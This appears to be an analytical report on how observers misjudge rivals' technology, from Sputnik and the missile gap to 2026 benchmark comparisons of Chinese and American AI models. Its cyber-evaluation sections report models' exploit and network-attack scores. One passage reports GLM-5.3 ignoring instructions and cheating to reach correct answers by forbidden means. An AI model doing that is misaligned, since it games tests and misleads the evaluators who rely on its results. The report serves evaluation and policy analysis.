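Twice a year the Top500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2021 Japan's Fugaku ranked first, at 0.44 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The fastest Chinese machine on the list dated from 2016 and ran at less than 0.1 exaflops. Anyone who relied on the ranking would have thought China was well behind and nobody had yet reached one exaflop.

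That same month, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine that was not on the list. The team reported 1.2 exaflops. The ranking uses more precise arithmetic, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the result showed that the machine was among the fastest in the world. Specialists also heard of a second Chinese machine in the same class, Tianhe-3. The first exascale computer on the list was the American machine Frontier, in May 2022.

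The Top500 depends on owners to submit their results, and the Chinese owners didn't. A common explanation is that they wanted to avoid attention after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under export restrictions in 2019 and 2021. The Sunway machine was hardly a secret, though, because its users published their work and won a prize for it. The ranking's organisers knew that the list was incomplete. People who used it as a quick summary of national strength were the most likely to be misled.

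### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, which shocked the American public. The press and several politicians accused the CIA of missing it. One congressman said the agency had been "asleep at the switch".

US intelligence had been forecasting a launch for years. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote a December 1955 estimate that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958 and a March 1957 estimate that they could do so that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an obvious interest in clearing its name, but the quoted estimates predate the launch.

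The Soviets had barely tried to hide their plans to launch a satellite. They announced them in 1955, and their scientists discussed them at conferences. In the summer of 1957, one scientist told a colleague that the launch would come "this September or October". American spy planes had also photographed activity at a missile range. The CIA still could not predict the launch date. On 30 September it circulated a report based on a scientific meeting in Washington, where a Soviet delegate had said that the satellite was still being tested. The Soviets launched Sputnik on the last day of that meeting.

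A correct forecast made little difference because President Eisenhower did not think it mattered who launched the first satellite. In 1955 his administration chose a Navy project with better scientific instruments over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. CIA officials had warned him that a Soviet first would damage American prestige, and his National Security Council had written much the same. After the Soviet launch, he did not reveal that he had known it was coming. Most members of Congress had never heard the forecasts, so they could reasonably think none existed.

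The forecasts were also less solid than their success suggests. An internal review found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Another pointed out that the CIA had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would.

### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik was also an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more of these missiles than America. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter declassified in 2011, compares the main estimates with a later count of the launchers the Soviets actually had. The table below adds the 1960 forecasts listed in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo to a senior CIA official,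 and the September 1961 figures from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
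| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Forecasts made in February 1960 for mid-1961 were at least 35 times too high. The joint estimate of September 1961 still overstated the current figure, but its forecast for 1963 was right.

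Analysts had some reason to expect a large force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The first Soviet ICBM was also performing well in continuing tests, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 in a period when an expert panel had expected 20 to 30. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range.

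Two CIA officials, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, were baffled by the lack of Soviet missile sites. The U-2 spy plane had not yet covered large parts of the Soviet Union, which could explain why no photograph showed one. But they had also asked American contractors what deploying missiles required, and Inlow estimated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Somebody should have noticed signs of work on that scale. The Air Force concluded instead that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and raised its forecast.

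Better sources eventually settled the question. The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights, but that August a satellite returned its first usable photographs. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically non-existent. By September the United States had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest deployment areas and had identified three missile complexes, all under construction.

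The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. It needed huge support facilities and could not stay fueled for long. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to build only a few and continue work on a smaller missile. American analysts had assumed that a country that kept testing a good missile would deploy it widely.

Self-interest may also have influenced the numbers. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which according to Parkinson and Potter supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy gave lower figures that were closest to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so self-interest may partly explain their figures too.

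### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Planners hoped the machines would understand speech and translate languages. Japan had recently beaten American companies in memory chips, so its plans were easy to believe. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. That year the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing programme and Britain its Alvey programme, both partly in response to Japan's project.

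By 1992 the Japanese researchers had spent about $400 million and built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that special hardware for logic offered little advantage. No one had found a way to get broadly intelligent behaviour from hand-written rules and facts, either. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project was a real attempt at leapfrogging, and Japan pursued it openly, with foreign visitors and published papers, so foreign observers could see its goals, budget and technical approach. They could not know whether the approach would work, but many of them treated Japan's success in making chips as evidence that it would.

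### Comparing the cases

An observer can miss a capability because it is hidden, because nobody measures it or because people misjudge what they see. Most of the cases involve more than one of these causes.

| Case | Where observers went wrong | What corrected them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Hidden, but analysts also misjudged evidence they had | Radioactive debris |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hidden | Defectors |
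| China's orbital glider | Preparations hidden; published research perhaps misjudged | The test |
| China's supercomputers | Not measured by the usual ranking | Chinese research papers |
| Sputnik | Forecasts hidden from the public; importance misjudged by the president | The launch and the public reaction |
| Missile gap | True numbers hidden, and the gaps filled with wrong assumptions | Satellites and a spy |
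| Fifth Generation | Misjudged | Ten years of results |

Of these cases, only the failure to detect the biological weapons programme can be explained by secrecy alone. More spying might have exposed the programme earlier, and it did end the false alarm over the missile gap. But it would have done little to help the analysts who already had the Bitterfeld figures, or Eisenhower, who had the right forecast and did not act on it.

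Analysts also erred in opposite directions over the bomb and the missile gap. In 1947 they explained away strong evidence of a big bomb programme, and in 1960 the Air Force explained away strong evidence against a big missile programme. Always assuming the worst would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. In both, analysts held on to an assumption about what the rival could or would do, and used it to decide which evidence to believe. They would have done better to ask what they should expect to see if the assumption were false. Inlow did roughly this when he worked out how many builders a large missile force would need.

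All the military cases involve large physical things, which eventually leave traces. An atomic explosion scatters debris across an ocean, and a missile complex is visible from orbit. A new training method for an AI system might leave no comparable trace.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

These seven cases are not good evidence that rivals often spring surprises, because people remember them for their drama. People write much less about accurate forecasts, for example when analysts expect a new radar in about 1975 and it arrives in 1976. They also write little about the foreign projects that analysts worried about for a year and then forgot when they came to nothing. More recent examples, such as the Chinese AI models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 or reports of secret chipmaking programmes, also became well known because they surprised people.

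Suppose an intelligence agency followed foreign projects for several decades and eight of them badly surprised it. If it followed 20 projects, it was wrong 40% of the time and should rethink how it works, but if it followed 800, it was wrong 1% of the time, an excellent record. Nobody could tell which from the eight famous cases alone. To work out the rate, someone would have to list the forecasts first and then check all of them, including the boring ones.

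The opposite error is also possible, because some secret programmes may never have been discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the Soviet biological programme might not be on the list. Nobody knows how many similar programmes are still secret, or ended without outsiders finding out.

Even well-documented cases can be misclassified. For years many people counted Sputnik as an intelligence failure, until declassified papers showed that the CIA had given warning. China's July 2021 test of an orbital glider, now classed as a surprise, could also be reclassified if the United States releases its estimates from before the test.

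## Tests that compare American and Chinese models

China's leading AI models are much easier for American analysts to examine than Soviet missiles were in the 1950s, because anyone with enough chips can download and run most of them. Testers still disagree about how far the models are behind American ones. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro, released in April 2026, matched American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it performed more like an American model that was eight months old.

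### How CAISI turns answers into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, which have private questions so that developers cannot train models on them. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. It requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that is semi-private, meaning that a few outsiders may have seen it.

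A simple average of the percentages would mean little, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model has taken every one. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

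A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and its chance of success approaches 1 as its ability rises above that difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave each domain equal weight, so mathematics, with three of V4 Pro's nine benchmarks, counted the same as abstract reasoning, with one.

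The results are easier to interpret as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this equation, a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

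To estimate the lag, CAISI plots the models' scores against their release dates. It draws one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, then measures the gap between them in months. The gap was about eight months. A simpler comparison gives the same result, since V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose by more than 50 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress. A different choice of tests can change the estimated lag by much more than two weeks.

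### How the choice of tests changes the answer

CAISI's own results show how DeepSeek could reach a more flattering conclusion. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its first row averages scores on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks: two in science, three in mathematics, and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix reported bugs in real software.

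| | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| PortBench (held-out, software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro appears to have caught up with a two-month-old American model in the first row, but it is well behind on the other three benchmarks. DeepSeek's report left out all three, though it would be unfair to blame DeepSeek for omitting PortBench, which is private.

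V4 Pro may have done better on public benchmarks because their questions, or questions much like them, were in its training data. But several of the six are also too easy to show much difference between current models. All three models in the table scored at least 90% on every mathematics test. CAISI's results can't fully distinguish these explanations, because its held-out tests are also among its hardest. Difficulty probably explains at least part of the gap, since V4 Pro did worst on the cyber benchmark, even though that benchmark's challenges come from a public website.

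Critics have objected that a tester can bias the result without meaning to. When a model has to use software tools over many steps, it may fail because of a bug in the test. A tester who looks harder for such bugs when an American model fails will make American models look better. Some suspect that a Chinese government laboratory would choose different tests and reach the opposite conclusion. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for an earlier evaluation, in September 2025, quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

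CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. It also committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. The five equally weighted domains may still not be a good summary of what matters.

The same disagreement arose over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The company placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within about the previous two months. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench it scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate of the lag seems to have fallen from eight months to six between April and June. Part of the fall may be because the GLM-5.2 evaluation had no abstract reasoning tests, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

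American developers also tend to report higher scores for their models than outsiders do. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares 194 pairs of published scores, one from the developer and one from an outsider, for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference, but it gives no reason to discount Chinese developers' scores while taking American ones at face value.

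### Lags, score gaps and open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI uses a method similar to CAISI's for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but also accounts for the fact that some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's figures are well within that range.

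A lag is how long one country takes to match another's earlier score, while a score gap is the difference in points between their best models on a single date. Suppose the leading models in Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, gain 2 points a month, and Estmark's best model is 10 points behind. Estmark's lag is five months. If Norland starts to gain 4 points a month and Estmark stays five months behind, the score gap grows to 20 points. If both countries' models get close to full marks, the score gap shrinks to almost nothing, whatever the lag.

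The most widely quoted score gap between American and Chinese models comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which put it at 2.7% in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

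That percentage has no real meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, nobody's votes would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 39-point gap is more informative because, on the usual chess-style scale, it implies that people would prefer Claude's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. So the two models were nearly level at giving answers that users like, which is a different skill from finding flaws in software or porting a program.

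The score gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put China's lag at two to three months. In late November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. A 3% score gap is compatible with either lag.

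Some testers compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. This leaves out closed Chinese models, but people often treat the result as a national comparison because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. In Stanford's figures, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 3.3%, while the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 2.7%, so China's best model on Arena cannot have been open-weight. The gap between open and closed models had also grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to that 3.3% while China was catching up.

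Epoch AI found on its own index that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a gap of 8 points can correspond to quite different lengths of time. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

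| Source | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, in The Next Web | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, by users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
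| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Chinese and American models, by score | About 3% |

Estimates of how far a given model lags depend on the index used. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent. None tested cyber skills, and few tested difficult mathematics.

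scaling01 then estimated the lag in several ways. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index it was about five months behind. Those estimates compare Kimi K3 with the American models that scored just above and below it. Trend lines like CAISI's gave 2.9 and 6.1 months instead. On the Artificial Analysis trend, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, while on Epoch AI's they would never do so. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent and coding tasks, so it is better evidence about everyday usefulness at work than about general ability. Epoch AI's index is probably the better guide to overall capability, although its score for Kimi K3 rested on only a few benchmarks.

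All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A government making plans may care more about how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The analyst scaling01 estimated this second lag for Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected users. Projecting the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it overall in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

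### Cyber tests of Kimi K3 and the GLM models

Governments have tested cyber skills more closely than any other area. AISI used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in cyber security. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests, so it is less likely that either result depends on a quirk in one set of tests.

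AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. In *Import AI 465*, he saw hints of this weakness in Kimi K3 and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but AISI's network results fit his view.

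These comparisons matched Chinese models with American ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. In July, when the two governments tested Kimi K3 together, it was still unclear whether Chinese developers could follow those jumps as quickly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.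 Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes' overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than their scores for other models.

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 less than a month later, on 14 August. The company presented it as a tool for defenders, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, given in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3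 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Outside testers confirmed much of this over the next few months:

- CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, noted.
- Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete software exploits on its own.
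- The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

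These results make it hard to rely on a six-month lag in cyber. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, slightly above Z.ai's 54% for GLM-5.3, and the two announcements came about four months apart. Z.ai may have run the test differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, a Chinese model seems to have come close to Mythos Preview in this one skill much sooner than the 11 months scaling01 projected for matching it overall. The lag may well be longer for multi-stage attacks, since GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios on every attempt.

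CNAS (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not just by how far behind they are. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous to the hospital even if a better American model exists. Someone deciding how to protect a network may therefore not need to know the lag, though the comparison still matters for judging which country is ahead.

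### Limits of the tests

No Chinese model that outsiders have been able to test has outperformed the best American models on overall measures of ability. This is fairly strong evidence against a general Chinese lead among released models, but much weaker evidence about models that developers have finished and not yet released. Uneven access could also make China look further behind than it is. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, and ran some American models with safeguards switched off, but it had to wait for Chinese developers to release their models.

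CAISI's equation gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is brilliant at one thing and mediocre at the rest. It also can't measure an ability that none of the benchmarks test, such as the one Estmark's trade-learning robot has. Ordinary language models from China also do well in some areas that CAISI does not count. scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 led a ranking for web page design and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks.

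Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into improving a model's performance. GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, though the prompt only specified how to lay out the answer. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Western testers also have more experience with American models, so any such error is more likely to make Chinese models look weaker.

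A model can also score well by cheating. In tests separate from its 13 attack scenarios, Irregular found GLM-5.3 ignoring instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model reaching right answers by forbidden means. A tester who checks only the answers would count those answers as successes. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence for this that outsiders cannot assess.

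Most of these comparisons ignore price. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, but V4 Pro's eight-month lag does not reflect those savings. UK AISI's figures show a much larger cost difference. One full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro made less progress per attempt, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts.

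## Forecasts and intelligence estimates, checked against events

Governments ask experts what a rival will build next, and some experts' judgements about China are now old enough to check. We can compare them with Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model from 2023 to January 2026 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months. The finding covers only general models that developers have released, so we can't use it to check claims about face recognition or drones.

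### Predictions from 2021 to 2026

*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, judged that China had already overtaken the United States in many AI "races". For AI as a whole, it used former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's description of China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor". Its indicators were product sales, financial markets, research papers, patents and international competitions. For example, the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek had 700 million users, almost twice as many as Apple's Siri.

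Figures like these showed who sold the most AI in 2021, but not who was best placed to build large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a year later, and Chinese developers have been catching up in that field ever since. Allison and colleagues therefore missed an American advance because it came in a field that the usual comparisons left out, and an analyst might miss a Chinese advance for the same reason. Schmidt was one of the paper's main sources and one of its outside reviewers, so his agreement with it adds little support.

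In February 2024 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a Pentagon symposium that the best models were still American but that China had "very meaningfully caught up". He did not expect China to pull ahead. By Epoch AI's measure, it was at least four months behind at the time. Wang also warned that the United States could fall behind without good ways of evaluating AI. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the Pentagon had just hired his company to evaluate models.

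At the same event Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who was advising the US military, said that Chinese organisations had outperformed America's largest cloud companies in two applications of AI that he would not name. He ranked language models fourth among his worries and did not name the first three.

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, makes a much more definite forecast: "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." RAND thought this would matter less than people feared, because the United States had about ten times as much compute. A country with fewer chips can still concentrate them on one excellent model, but it can't train as many such models at once or serve as many customers. The forecast suited RAND's argument that Washington should keep its export controls even if a Chinese model drew level.

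China did not catch up with the United States in 2025 on Epoch AI's index, and CAISI still found it about eight months behind in spring 2026. But RAND's forecast did not specify which test would count, and the two countries' best models were nearly equal in Arena's user votes by March 2026.

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, published *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) a week after RAND's commentary. The report estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, based partly on similar user votes. It said Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors, but that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030. It also allowed that a new algorithm could change the outcome. Nobody can score the main forecast until 2030, and even then people may disagree about how long a Chinese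 lead would have to last to count as sustained.

U.S. intelligence agencies are even more cautious. The AI section of the annual threat assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) places the United States in the "leading position". It calls China "the most capable competitor", which "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The section doesn't estimate how far behind China is or how likely it is to succeed. In the previous year's assessment, quoted by Dawn, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States by 2030. They were expressing confidence that a plan existed, and China's State Council had published one in 2017.

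In 1960 the agencies gave numerical estimates of Soviet missile launchers, so historians can now calculate how wrong they were. The 2026 public assessment contains no comparable number for AI. The agencies give policymakers more information in classified form, so they may have made firmer forecasts there.

At a summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He blamed a lack of compute, of which he thought American laboratories had ten to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Lin had inside knowledge of Chinese AI development, but a Chinese developer hoping to avoid further export controls also has a reason to sound unthreatening.

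### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company that had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent one, o1, four months earlier, without explaining how it was trained. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the weights. Until then, most Western observers had thought Chinese models were much further behind.

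The following week Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history. Investors seemed to conclude that if DeepSeek could do this cheaply, American companies might not need so many chips.

People who had read DeepSeek's papers had less reason to be surprised:

- In February 2024 it described the training technique behind R1 in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. A model writes several answers to the same problem and a scoring system grades them. The training program then makes answers like the better ones more likely.
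- In May 2024 it published the design of DeepSeek-V2, which cut the cost of training and running a large model.
- In November 2024 it put a preview of R1 online.
- In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that gave the cost.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. The company wrote that this covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, likens this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. DeepSeek did spend less than its American rivals, but the difference was much smaller than the headlines implied.

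thezvi gives several other reasons for the panic. DeepSeek offered a free app that displayed the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's did not, so users saw something new to them. The company also released R1 just before a series of American models, and within two weeks it was clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. thezvi puts DeepSeek's overall lag at the time at roughly eight months, although it had matched some important features of o1 sooner.

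R1 was therefore a fast catch-up along a path that OpenAI had opened. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so DeepSeek had to work out much of it independently. But DeepSeek's engineers knew it could be done, just as Soviet physicists knew from the start that an atomic bomb was possible.

Newspapers called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Recorded Future compared it instead with the missile gap, because American leaders were again acting on poor information about a rival's strength. The Sputnik comparison fits the release fairly well, since specialists, unlike the public, had been warned. The missile gap better fits what followed, when many people in Washington came to believe that China was about to take the lead.

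### Kimi K3

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, on 16 July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Moonshot had only about 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that unnamed analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027.

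Some commentators said the race was level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opens by claiming that America's commanding lead is "gone", and relies mainly on Arena's rankings. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot itself had claimed less, writing in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

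An estimate of weeks fits the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was about a month and a half behind, but not Epoch AI's broader index, where scaling01 put the lag at about five months.

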